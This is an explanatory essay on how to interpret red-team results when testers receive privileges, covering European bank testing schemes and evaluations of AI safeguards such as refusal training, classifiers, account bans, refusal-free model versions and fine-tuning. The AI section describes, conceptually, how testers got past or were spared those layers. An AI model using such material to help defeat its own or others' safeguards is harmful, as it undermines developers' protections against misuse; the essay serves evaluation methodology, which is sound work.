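# How to read red-team results when the testers were given privileges

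## Red teams, privileges and what counts as a result

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that a system's owner uses to attack the system and find its weaknesses. Banks, utilities, airports and AI companies all run such tests. The testers rarely start from the same position as an outsider. The owner may give them a plan of the network or a working account, or let them continue after a guard has caught them. Anyone reading the result then has to decide how much of it was due to that help.

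*Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, the security firm mnemonic's account of its own work, describes a test that shows the difficulty. The test was run under TIBER (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), the European scheme in which banks and other institutions let hired testers attack their live systems. mnemonic's team had to play an attacker who gets in through internet-facing machines. The client had only a few of these, and after weeks of attempts the team had not got in. The team asked for and received some information about the machines, but still made no progress. The client's own staff then installed a foothold for the team, with the consent of the authority overseeing the test, and the team completed the entire scenario from there.

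mnemonic leaves the client unnamed. Suppose it was a bank, and that the scenario ended at the payment system. What has the bank learned? Somebody on the board will point out that the outer defences held for weeks and that the testers got in only because a colleague let them in. Somebody else will answer that a single foothold was all it took. mnemonic's testers expected the complaint that this was cheating, and they reply that the test exists to teach the organisation as much as possible, not to prove that they can find a rare flaw. That is a fair defence of how they spent the client's time. It doesn't tell the board how worried to be.

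The same problem affects whole programmes of tests. Maijoor (2023), executive director of supervision at the Dutch central bank, reported that the bank had coordinated over 40 TIBER tests in five years, and that in many of them the testers got into critical parts of the institutions' systems. Maijoor gave these figures in *Managing climate and environmental related risk*, a speech about cyber security despite its printed title, but did not say in how many cases the testers had help. Without that number, the results are equally consistent with a sector that outsiders can easily break into and one with good outer defences but poor inner ones. Such results will become more common because these tests are now compulsory for the largest financial institutions in the EU, as Maijoor (2025) noted in *Cyber resilience in an age of geopolitical tensions*.

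### Threat models and privileges

Any answer for the board depends on which attackers the bank is worried about. A threat model describes who might attack, with what skill, resources and access, and why. In CBEST, the British counterpart of TIBER, specialist firms choose attackers that they consider plausible and severe for the institution. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), which draws on 13 assessments, lists state actors, organised criminal groups and malicious insiders among the attackers that testers most often played, and compromised suppliers among the most frequent scenarios. A malicious employee already has a foothold inside the network, while a criminal group has to gain one or go through a supplier that already has one.

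A privilege is information, access, help, time or relief from a restriction that a tester receives without having to earn it. AI papers often call this an "affordance". The foothold in mnemonic's test was a privilege. If the team had found its own way in, the same foothold would have been an achievement, although everything afterwards might have looked identical.

A privilege is obtainable if an attacker in the threat model could get it, or something equivalent, with the time and money that attacker would be willing to spend. Elsewhere in the same test, the client gave mnemonic's team details of a system the team was trying to reach. The team later concluded that, given the time, it could have assembled most of them itself. An attacker willing to spend that time could therefore gather similar information without the client's help.

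Testers can also find footholds that nobody granted them. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a test in which the first attempts from outside failed. The testers then found an opening that an earlier round of security testing had left behind. It was the same kind of foothold that mnemonic's client installed on purpose.

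### Levels of knowledge, and the other kinds of privilege

Testers have older terms for one part of this, how much inside knowledge they are given. In a black-box test they start with none. In a white-box test the owner shows them everything relevant, such as designs, source code and settings. Grey-box tests cover the wide range in between. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) classes a test as grey-box once the institution adds information to what the testers have gathered. It also expects that an advanced attacker, with more time and no legal or ethical scruples, could have obtained the same information.

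These labels describe only how much the testers know. They don't cover mnemonic's foothold, because a team can have access to the inside of a network without knowing anything about it. The labels are even less clear for AI models, where "white-box" usually means that the tester can inspect or alter the model's internal parameters, which is a matter of access as much as knowledge.

mnemonic sorts the help it asks for into information, assistance and access, and prefers them in that order, so as to take the least help that will keep the test moving. Assistance means that somebody does a task the testers cannot do within the limits of the test. On one occasion the client had a member of staff do, on request, something that the testers could otherwise have seen only after a long wait. They still had to exploit the moment themselves.

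Bank testers usually have less time than the attackers they imitate. According to mnemonic, an advanced attacker has six months to two years, while a red team has four to six weeks per scenario. The ECB requires at least 12 weeks of active testing for the exercise as a whole. Twelve weeks is a handicap if the threat model is a foreign intelligence service, but a considerable privilege if it is an amateur who would give up after a weekend. Money can also be a handicap or a privilege. mnemonic contrasts attackers backed by a state or organised crime with red teams that buy commercial tools on a budget, but a company that lets its testers use a costly service for free gives them an advantage over attackers who would have to pay for it.

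Relief from penalties is the easiest privilege to overlook, because the testers aren't visibly given anything. Under the ECB's rules, if the institution's staff detect the testers beyond doubt, the few insiders who know about the test propose measures that allow it to continue. A real intruder who was detected would probably lose access, and might have to start again against defenders who were now looking for them. For an AI company's testers, the equivalent is an account that the company has agreed not to close, no matter how alarming its requests are.

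### The safeguards around a hosted AI model

A safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting harmful help from an AI system. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, groups safeguards by what they do. System safeguards stop people who have access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards stop such people from having access at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. The paper also recommends that developers state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them, which amounts to a threat model.

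Many people use hosted AI models, which they reach over the internet. These models run on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Every request passes through those computers, so the developer can put several layers of safeguards between the user and the model.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that sort text into acceptable and suspect. An input classifier examines the request before the model answers, and an output classifier examines the answer and may block it before the user has received all of it. In the Institute's terms, these classifiers are system safeguards. Identity checks and bans restrict access. Identity checks limit who can open an account or use the riskier functions. If an account's requests look like misuse, the company bans it, and the user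 has to find another account, and perhaps another identity, before trying again.

A privilege can switch off any one of these layers for the testers and leave the rest running. Testers whose accounts can't be banned can make many clumsy attempts to get past the classifiers, while an outsider might lose the account early on. Testers who work on the model with its classifiers removed learn about its refusal training but nothing about the classifiers. Both arrangements are legitimate, but "the testers obtained harmful answers" would describe a different finding in each case. The Institute's principles leave out theft of the model itself. A thief with a copy would still face the refusal training, at least at first, but none of the outer layers.

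### Breach, no breach and the trouble with "failure"

A test ends in a breach if the red team reaches the goal set for it, and in no breach otherwise. People who write up these tests use the word "failure" for both results. In *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA calls the testers' first attempts from outside "failed", meaning that the attack did not work. In a 2026 advisory that Paganini (2026) quotes in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, the same agency writes that one organisation "failed to detect or contain the activity", meaning that the defence did not work. A column headed "failures" in a table of red-team results might count either result.

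The ECB writes that a red-team test does not end in a "pass or fail", and *TIBER-EU*, a short introduction from the Dutch and German central banks, says the same. This policy is about grading institutions, and it is probably wise, since a bank that expects a grade has a reason to make the test easy. Whether the testers reached their goals is a separate factual question, and the ECB requires the red team's report to list which goals they reached and which they did not, along with any help they received.

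The ECB calls these goals "flags", and a single test has several. According to mnemonic, a TIBER test typically covers at least three scenarios, so one test can result in a breach in one scenario and no breach in another, and neither result describes the institution as a whole.

The advisory that Paganini quotes covers CISA's simultaneous tests of two American organisations, a government services body and a water utility. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) recounts that the testers got into three workstations at the utility, and the defenders cut them off after about two, ten and twenty minutes. The utility's staff then gave them a foothold on a chosen machine so that the test could go on. From it they took full control of the network and reached sensitive business systems, but the defenders blocked them when they tried to move on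 to the control network. The testers therefore had the same privilege when they breached the business systems and when they failed to breach the control network.

Commentators interpreted the same advisory very differently. Paganini's headline describes both organisations as "fully compromised". WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), written for the water industry, finds the results encouraging because the utility caught the break-in so fast. Both interpretations are defensible, since WaterISAC mostly covers what the testers managed unaided, while Paganini's headline describes where they ended up after the utility had helped them.

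### Three claims

A red team can reach its goal or fail, with or without a given privilege, so there are four possible results. Three claims about these results need examining.

*A breach that starts from a privilege attackers could obtain is evidence about real threats.* If an attacker could get the same foothold and would find it worth the effort, the route the testers took from it is open to that attacker too. The board member who dismisses the result because "we let them in" needs evidence that nobody else could get in. At the water utility, the testers had gained a foothold three times without help but lost it within twenty minutes each time, so what the staff gave them was a foothold that lasted. The relevance of the result therefore depends on whether a criminal group could get a lasting foothold, which the three earlier entries do not establish.

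*Failing to break in without the privilege does not show that a system is safe.* The defences may have been good, or the testers may have lacked something that a real attacker would have had. Either could explain mnemonic's result after weeks at the perimeter, since the attackers it was imitating can spend up to two years. In the earlier CISA test, a report written after the first attempts from outside would have recorded no breach, even though anyone who kept looking could still have found the forgotten opening.

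*If testers had a privilege and still found no way in, their failure can't be explained by the lack of that privilege.* When mnemonic's team first failed to get in, the reason could have been that it lacked information about the client's machines. The team then received some information and still found no way in, so the lack of those details no longer explains the result. The team may have had too little time, money or skill, or needed other information that the client did not think to provide. The perimeter may also have been well built.

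## What a granted privilege stands for

mnemonic's testers asked for help because they worked under limits that the attackers they were imitating would not have had. Besides having less time and money, testers have to obey the law and avoid doing damage. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs the compulsory tests of financial institutions in the EU, they may not destroy equipment without permission, deliberately interrupt critical services or stray onto systems outside the agreed scope. mnemonic mentions another limit that is easy to miss: its testers must avoid doing anything that could expose the whole test, whereas a gang that intends to lock up the bank's files and demand a ransom may not mind if somebody notices.

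Some differences favour the red team. The same regulation normally requires an outside red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. An amateur attacker working alone lacks both the colleagues and the professional experience.

A privilege that makes up for one of the testers' limits stands for something the attacker has. A password that the bank hands over in week three might stand for the months a patient intruder would have spent getting it. This assumes that the intruder has months to spend and could get the password given enough time, and either assumption could be wrong.

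### Kerckhoffs's principle

The argument for giving testers information is older than computers. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in *La cryptographie militaire* that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system. Only the key, a short secret that the correspondents could change whenever they liked, had to stay hidden. In 1949, the mathematician Claude Shannon reduced this to the assumption that the enemy knows the system.

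The reasoning is practical. An army uses the same cipher for years and thousands of people handle it, so somebody eventually captures a manual. Replacing the whole system is slow and expensive compared with replacing a key.

The principle justifies some red-team privileges much better than others. The layout of a bank's network, the names of its security products and the design of an AI company's classifiers are all part of the system. Employees and suppliers know them, and the owner can't change them quickly. But a password is a key, so anyone who gives testers one needs a separate argument about how an attacker would have got it.

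Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that attackers know how the system works, whether or not they actually do. A particular attacker may never learn this, in which case a test breach that depended on the knowledge overstates the risk. Designers accept that error because understating the risk is worse. A defence that works only while its design stays secret can fail as soon as someone leaks it. A test is called conservative if its errors overstate the risk and do not understate it.

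### Leg-ups in European bank testing

European bank testers call the help they receive a leg-up. It comes from the control team, the small group that manages the test for the institution without the defenders' knowledge. The European Commission defines a leg-up as assistance or information that lets the testers continue along an attack path "where they are not able to advance on their own". There must be no other reasonable alternative, which can be because time or resources are short.

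This definition includes help that an attacker could not have obtained. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) lists lack of time, lack of knowledge about the business, and successful protection by the institution among the reasons testers may get stuck. In the last case, help takes the testers past a defence that worked so that they can test the next one, rather than making up for a limit on the testers. This is a sensible way to use an expensive exercise, but a reader who takes every leg-up to represent an attacker's advantage will overestimate the threat.

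The Commission makes the help easy for insiders to trace. Before the attack begins, the testers' plan must set out the possible leg-ups for each attack path and the deadlines for providing them. The control team and the supervising authority must both approve the plan and any leg-up the testers add later. The leg-ups then appear in the testers' report and in the institution's summary for the authority. The attestation that the authority issues at the end must give the dates, the length of the active test and certain details of its scope, but it need not mention leg-ups or whether the testers reached their flags.

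Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, sets out more detailed rules in its *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023), which sorts leg-ups by reason and by type. A time-saving leg-up speeds up something the testers could have done themselves. A resource-saving one replaces equipment or money they lack, and an ethical one takes the place of acts that would put the institution or its staff at unacceptable risk. mnemonic adds operational and IT risk to these reasons, for steps that might damage the client's systems or give the test away. Both Norges Bank and mnemonic's testers divide leg-ups by type into information, access and assistance.

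Like mnemonic, Norges Bank prefers giving testers information to giving them access. The less help testers receive, the fewer claims about the attacker a reader has to accept. Access can also change the threat model. Norges Bank observes that an access leg-up usually skips the initial break-in and moves the test towards an insider scenario. It considers insider scenarios no less valid than attacks from outside. That is reasonable, but the tested institution should then describe the result as a test against insiders.

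In a worked example, Norges Bank records what each leg-up "compensates for" and the requirement for activating it. The "compensates for" entry is the claim about the attacker, and the activation requirement is usually what the testers must have tried first. Norges Bank also allows leg-ups to go "much further" than making up for differences between testers and attackers, so readers have reason to be sceptical of each "compensates for" entry.

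### Passwords, accomplices and unknown flaws

Computers usually store a password as a hash, a scrambled version that doesn't directly reveal the password. Someone who steals the hash can recover the password only by making many guesses, and longer, more random passwords take more guesses. In Norges Bank's example, the testers have obtained a hash but failed to crack it. The control team may then give them the password if it believes an attacker with enough time could have cracked the hash.

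Giving testers a password they would otherwise have to crack stands for computing power. mnemonic points out that attackers can rent plenty of it, while red teams often cannot because of their budgets and the risk to the client. The leg-up is fair only if an attacker could crack that password while it is still in use. The control team can check this because it knows the password, or at least the rules for choosing one.

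Suppose the attacker can try 100 billion guesses a second. An ordinary keyboard offers 95 characters, so a random eight-character password has 95⁸ possibilities, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, and the attacker could try them all in about 18 hours. With twelve random characters, this would take about 170,000 years. (People rarely choose random passwords, so real ones tend to be cracked sooner.) If the control team gives its testers the eight-character password, it saves them less than a day of guessing, but this attacker could not have got the twelve-character password from the hash, so a breach that depended on it would need some other justification.

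The accomplice is a leg-up for phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick staff into opening something harmful. If nobody falls for the testers' messages, a member of the control team can knowingly run the testers' program on a machine inside the network. Norges Bank assumes that some user would eventually comply, and that a real attacker has fewer scruples than the testers about how to persuade people.

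This is plausible for a large institution. If each recipient has a 2% chance of clicking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients clicks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But any recipient might also report the attack, which the accomplice never does. So the attacker would have to get his click before reports led the defenders to shut him out. A bank that runs phishing exercises for its staff may have figures for both clicks and reports.

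Norges Bank's activation requirement is well designed because it ensures that the accomplice stands in only for a careless colleague. The testers can have an accomplice only if their messages failed because staff didn't click, not because a technical control blocked the attack. Norges Bank notes that even with an accomplice, the testers may not gain access to the network.

Remote code execution is the ability to run one's own programs on someone else's machine from a distance. When testers can't achieve it, the control team may provide it, on the assumption that an attacker with enough resources would eventually find or buy a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Testers qualify for this help once they have tried several approaches without success within a reasonable time.

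Much more has to be true of this attacker. He must know of a flaw in the particular software the institution exposes to the internet, or have the money to buy one. He must also be willing to use it on this target, although each use risks revealing it to people who could fix it. The control team can't look up unreported flaws the way it can look up a password policy. The activation requirement doesn't help much either, since a well-built perimeter would satisfy it as easily as an unskilled red team would. The same argument would justify the leg-up at any institution, however good its outer defences, so a breach that starts from the leg-up is not evidence about those defences.

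### mnemonic's web shell

The foothold that mnemonic's client installed was a leg-up of this kind. It was a web shell, a program on a web server that lets someone control the server from outside, and the attacker the testers were imitating typically gets in this way. mnemonic recorded that the leg-up made up for not finding a usable flaw in the time available, and that it was to be activated only if two weeks of testing from outside and an information leg-up had both failed.

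mnemonic supported the request with threat intelligence and earlier incidents, in which attackers of this calibre had broken into web servers. These are good evidence that such groups get into some organisations. They are weaker evidence about a client that exposed only a few relevant servers, because the earlier victims may have exposed many more. mnemonic is fairly frank about the weakness. It describes the web shell as about as far as it is willing to stretch when asking for help, and it concedes that the arrangement meant "sacrificing some realism". In its view the long scenario that followed was worth it.

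Because the testers were given access and did not have to break in, the defenders also lost the chance to notice them during the weeks of probing that a break-in would have taken.

Elsewhere in the same test, mnemonic took care to preserve the defenders' chances to detect its testers. The testers spent a full week looking for details of the target system before receiving them. They also had an administrator log in to a server they controlled and took the access from there, because receiving the password would not have left the same traces. So even when a privilege stands for something an attacker would easily get, granting it can spoil part of the test.

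### Leg-ups that testers may not have

Norges Bank forbids the control team to switch off security controls, because the test would no longer reflect what the institution can really do and the results would be invalid. The control team may not hand over the final flag either, because the institution would learn nothing more from that scenario. It may hand over an intermediate goal, such as a particular set of credentials, if the testers still have work to do afterwards. It may not give direct access to critical accounts where a mistake could seriously disrupt the business, unless it knows the system well enough to guide the testers or brings in a specialist who does. mnemonic follows nearly the same rules.

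Norges Bank's rules permit the web shell but not the disabling of a control, even though the web shell also took testers past a defence. Testers who start from a foothold still face every defence between that machine and the flag, in its normal condition. But if the control team has switched off the software that detects intruders, the testers face a weaker institution than the real one at every later step where that software would have mattered.

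### Privileges in tests of AI safeguards

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company disabled some of its mitigations and the system that bans accounts while the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its protections against biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and covered the safeguards in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the Institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with certain guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also let the Institute read the reasoning of the monitors, the AI models that check for misuse. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

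Norges Bank's prohibition does not apply directly here, because the Institute tested components separately as well as the finished system, and OpenAI strengthened those components between rounds.

OpenAI writes that real attackers would not have these resources and conditions. It has an interest in that conclusion, which makes the weaknesses found by the Institute seem less alarming. The claim is also too broad, because an attacker does not need the same privilege if something else would have the same effect. The table below applies Norges Bank's question to three of the privileges OpenAI granted and to one more, fine-tuning access. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples, which can change its behavior and weaken its refusals.

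| Privilege | What it compensates for | What would have to be true of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the safeguards | Time spent working out the design from outside | He can study the service for long enough, or someone with inside knowledge tells him |
| A model version without refusals | The effort of getting past refusal training | He has a dependable way to make the normal model comply, or a copy that he can retrain |
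| Waived bans | The cost of replacing closed accounts | He can get new accounts, and new identities if necessary, as fast as the company closes the old ones |
| Fine-tuning access | A fine-tuning service or a copy of the model | The developer sells him fine-tuning, publishes the model or loses it to a thief |

Kerckhoffs's principle applies most clearly to safeguard details, because people change employers, documents leak, and an outsider can learn something from which requests the service blocks. It is harder to apply to the monitors' reasoning, which outsiders have no ordinary way to see. But OpenAI provided that reasoning so that the Institute could find weaknesses more efficiently, so it stands for time that an attacker might instead spend on more trial and error.

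But more trial and error would also trigger more moderation flags. OpenAI reports that towards the end of the work the Institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, one that works across many harmful requests, and triggered a large number of flags while developing it. OpenAI expects that a real attacker would have been noticed and eventually banned. So an attacker can make up for missing information only if he can also cope with the bans, which depends on what new accounts cost him. The Institute had both the extra information and protection from bans, and a reader who judges these privileges separately will miss how much each adds to the other.

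Evaluators often use a model version without refusals to measure how much the model could help somebody who had already got past its safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends such versions for estimating the upper limit of a model's dangerous capabilities. A harmful answer from one isn't evidence that testers can defeat refusal training, because they were given a model without refusals. The answer can still be part of a real breach if classifiers were running and the testers had to get past them.

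How fair it is to let testers fine-tune a model depends mostly on how the developer releases it. The evaluation organisation METR (2024) advises evaluators to measure what a model can do after plausible improvements, partly because the threat model may include somebody who fine-tunes it. If the developer publishes the model for download, anyone with the skill and the computers can fine-tune it, so testers who aren't allowed to are at a disadvantage compared with real attackers. If the model stays on the developer's computers and customers can't fine-tune it there, the privilege stands for an attacker who has stolen the model.

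Early access is an easier privilege to judge. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system's parts fit together. It later tested the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. Combined with another attack, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's early access stands for weeks that anyone could have spent studying the product after launch.

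Granting privileges also creates risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked details of classifiers and ways to bypass them could help attackers, and that a malicious evaluator could misuse a model that doesn't refuse. Norges Bank has a similar concern about critical accounts, and its remedy is to have a knowledgeable staff member guide the testers. Charnock and colleagues' suggestions include interfaces that let evaluators examine a model without direct access to its parameters.

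### The EU Code of Practice

AI companies have no equivalent of the Commission's regulation on leg-ups. The closest equivalent in Europe is a voluntary code meant to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapter on safety and security, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains a provision similar in purpose to Norges Bank's "compensates for" entry.

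This provision concerns elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do, for example with better prompts, extra tools or fine-tuning. Companies that sign the Code commit to at least matching the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario they are examining. If a company is worried about a well-funded group, its evaluators must get at least as much out of the model as that group could. Signatories must also use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk of missing a capability, so their evaluators may go well beyond what a realistic misuser could manage.

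The Code's provisions on resources, by contrast, are based on what the evaluation needs, and do not tie the evaluators' time, budget or access to those of a likely misuser. Evaluation teams should get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. They should also get relevant information, enough computing power and engineering support. Under the Code, giving them at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Signatories must give independent outside evaluators adequate resources on the same terms.

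Much the same applies to tests of safeguards. Signatories must test safeguards under adversarial pressure, and more thoroughly the more they rely on them to judge a risk acceptable. But the duty to match misusers appears only in the provision on elicitation. A company could follow the Code's 20-day guideline and still leave readers unsure whether its testers had more or less time than a plausible attacker.

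The Code's glossary contains one threat model with figures. It defines "non-state external threats" as operations by attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and start without any access to the target organisation. The definition covers attacks on an organisation, such as the theft of a model, and not misuse by a customer, but it is precise enough to judge a test by. A red team that imitated these attackers for 20 business days would have less time than they would. If the team were given a foothold inside the company, that would be a privilege, because the attackers would have to gain one themselves.

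Outside evaluators of AI models often get less than the Code's 20 days. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also complain that the Code doesn't make clear what it means by "appropriate" access, and they propose three levels. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information, the middle one grey-box access with substantial information, and the highest white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest the highest level when a model has a step change in capabilities, when a release decision depends on the results, or when privacy-preserving tools can protect the model.

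They argue that wider access would make evaluations more accurate, because evaluators would miss fewer dangerous capabilities and also exaggerate fewer. The argument is convincing for capabilities, where the question is what the model can do, but less so for safeguards, where the question is what a particular attacker can get out of it. Testers with more access than that attacker may find weaknesses the attacker could never reach. The proposed access levels would not solve this problem, because the same level can stand for different attackers. White-box access might stand for anyone with an internet connection if the developer has published the model, or for a thief if it has not.

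## What each of the four possible results supports

Each combination of privilege and outcome supports a different conclusion.

| | Breach | No breach |
|---|---|---|
| Testers lacked the privilege | The attack is open to anyone with at least the testers' access and skill | This team did not get through, but a better team, or one with the privilege, still might |
| Testers had the privilege | The attack is open to anyone with similar skill who can get the privilege or a substitute for it | Lack of the privilege did not stop the team. The defence also holds against attackers without it, if the team came close to the best possible attack |

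CISA's test of the water utility produced three of these results. The testers did not breach the utility while they worked unaided. The staff then gave them a foothold, from which they breached the business systems but not the control network.

### Why extra privileges cannot hurt an attacker

Write s(P) for the best success rate open to an attacker with privileges P. This is the rate he would reach if he picked the most effective attack that P allows, assuming that his skill, his budget, the target and the goal stay the same. Now let Q be a larger set of privileges that contains everything in P. Then

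s(P) ≤ s(Q).

An attacker can do anything with Q that he can do with P, because he can ignore what he does not need. For example, if an outsider's best attack works 5% of the time and someone gives him a plan of the network, he can run the same attack without the plan and still succeed 5% of the time.

This holds only if privileged testers keep every option an outsider has. Suppose a bank gives its testers a working account on condition that they use no other way in, and its defenders happen to watch that account closely. Q no longer contains P, because the testers have lost every other route, and they may do worse than an outsider. The two rates must also refer to the same system. If an AI company gives privileged testers a prototype and outsiders later face a different version, the inequality does not apply.

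The success rate in a red team's report is not a measurement of s(P). It is an estimate, based on the attempts the team made, of t(P), the rate that particular team would average with privileges P. No team can beat the best attack open to it, so t(P) is at most s(P) and may be far lower. A team can do worse with more privileges, for instance if it wastes a week of a two-week test on reading documents. That wouldn't contradict the inequality, which concerns the best attack rather than the one the team chose.

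Suppose a team makes twenty independent attempts without a breach. If its true success rate were above about 14% per attempt, the chance of twenty failures in a row would be below 5%, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049. This puts a rough ceiling of 14% on the team's success rate per attempt. It doesn't put a ceiling on s, because somebody else may know an attack that works every time. More failed attempts by the same team with the same ideas would lower the ceiling on the team's own rate but still wouldn't limit s.

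Anyone who can alter a model's internal parameters can also type ordinary requests into it, so their best possible attack must be at least as good as that of someone who can only type. There is some evidence that the attacks people actually have follow this ordering. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared both kinds of attack on models trained to forget or withhold dangerous knowledge. The success of some, but not all, attacks that altered the model correlated with the success of typed attacks that the researchers had set aside as a check. Light fine-tuning could also serve as a conservative guide to those typed attacks. These results give evaluators a practical reason to ask for the privilege of altering the model, although the correlation is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has invented yet.

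### What carries over from a breach

A breach by a team without privileges is the hardest of the four results to explain away. Any attacker with at least the same access and skill could use the same attack, so nobody needs to argue about whether a real attacker could have obtained privileges. For example, if an airport tester with an ordinary ticket carries a banned item through screening, any equally prepared passenger could do the same, and the airport can't reply that it gave the tester special access.

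The owner can still question whether the testers really had no privileges. A team that tested the same client last year remembers things about its network, and almost every authorised tester knows he won't be prosecuted, so he may take risks that would deter a real attacker.

A breach by testers with many years' experience also doesn't show that an amateur could have managed it at the time. But once somebody has worked out the attack, less skilled people may be able to repeat it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, therefore rates two phases of an attack separately. Identification means devising the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another card, and ENISA assumes that a different person does this from step-by-step instructions. This person may need far less expertise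 than the inventor. ENISA admits that this is the worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they know. For a bank, the practical question is whether its testers' attack would still be difficult for somebody who had read their report.

Evidence of a breach with privileges Q applies only to attackers who can get Q or something equivalent. For an attacker with less than Q, the ordering implies only that the best success rate is no higher than s(Q), so it could be zero.

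Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, has a sensible rule for such breaches. A laboratory judges a product against attackers of a stated strength, which the standard calls their attack potential. An attack that those attackers could carry out counts against certification. If the laboratory uses its own expertise to find an attack that only a stronger attacker could carry out, the product can still pass, but the laboratory records the weakness as a "residual vulnerability" for customers who face stronger attackers.

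### What carries over from no breach

If the best attack with privileges Q succeeds no more than 1% of the time, the best attack with fewer privileges can't succeed more often than that either. The main reason to give testers more privileges than an attacker would have is that one test can then cover a range of weaker attackers.

A report of no breach describes one team's attempts, but the argument depends on a premise about the best attack. In the notation above, the report is evidence that t(Q) is low, while the conclusion requires s(Q) to be low. A privileged team may fall short of the best attack for reasons unrelated to its privileges. Nobody can prove that a team found the best attack available, except perhaps for very simple systems.

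A weaker premise is often enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical AI developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse below some threshold. The threat model is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The red team must have affordances equal to or greater than the novice's, and individual testers must be more competent on average than individual novices, competitively resourced and well incentivised. If these conditions hold, the developer needs to know only that novices would do no better than the team did, not that the team found the best attack.

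This premise is much easier to defend, but it is a claim about averages. A popular AI product might attract thousands of would-be misusers but be tested by a red team of only twenty, and one unusually clever or lucky novice might beat all twenty. Clymer and colleagues answer part of this worry by having the red team continue after release and draw on black markets and social media, as users would. Their argument also covers only about a month, a period they chose to illustrate how long a developer might need to react. Testing that finds no breach therefore has to be repeated, while a breach remains informative until someone fixes the weakness.

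Finding no breach without privileges is still weaker evidence of security. It doesn't show that the system is safe from attackers with more privileges than the testers had, since they may have a better attack. Even for attackers with the same privileges, the conclusion again depends on the team being good enough to find the attacks that exist.

### Source code and two weeks, or no code and two years

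The ordering works only when one set of privileges contains the other. Suppose testers get the source code of a bank's payment software and two weeks to attack it, while the attacker in the threat model has two years but no source code. Neither success nor failure by the testers shows whether that attacker would succeed, unless someone argues for how much attack time the code makes up for, as supporters of a leg-up do.

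Suppose an engineer estimates that the attacker could learn everything useful in the code by studying the software from outside for 18 months. The attacker would then have six months left to use what he had learned, about thirteen times as long as the testers' two weeks. If the testers broke in, he could too, provided he is as skilled as they are. But their failure wouldn't mean that he would fail, because he would have more time.

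If the engineer estimates three years, the attacker runs out of time before he has the equivalent of the code, so a breach that depended on it no longer shows that he could get in. But the testers started with more knowledge than he could collect in two years, so if even the best attack from that starting point fails, his will fail too, as long as he gains only knowledge in that time. He might gain more than that, because over two years the bank will install new software and other people will publish new flaws.

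The bank has to interpret either result using the same assumption about whether an outsider could have reconstructed the code. If it dismisses a breach because no outsider could have done so, it may fairly take comfort from no breach under the same conditions. If it thinks an outsider would have done so fairly quickly, a breach is serious and no breach is only mildly reassuring. The bank would do well to settle on an estimate before the test, when it doesn't yet know which answer it would prefer.

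Smartcard laboratories score attacks using ENISA's published point system. Each attack gets points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and number of cards it requires, and a higher total means a harder attack. A card counts as resistant to the strongest class of attacker only if every practical attack on it scores at least 31 points.

Different fields use different rates. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, gives the range of points for each factor in slides that compare the smartcard scale with the general Common Criteria scale. The table below applies both scales to two invented attacks. For smartcards, it counts only the identification phase, on the assumption that the two attacks would be equally easy to repeat.

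| What the attack requires | Smartcard points | General points |
|---|---|---|
| Critical design information and a few days' work | 6 + 2 = 8 | 11 + 1 = 12 |
| Public information and more than six months' work | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 19 = 19 |

The attack that needs secret documents is the harder of the two on the smartcard scale but much the easier on the general scale. The scales run to different totals, so only the order within each column is meaningful. Experienced evaluators use both scales, and applying a rate from one field to another could put two attackers in the wrong order. The smartcard scale's highest time category is "more than four months", so it would treat a two-year attack and a five-month one alike.

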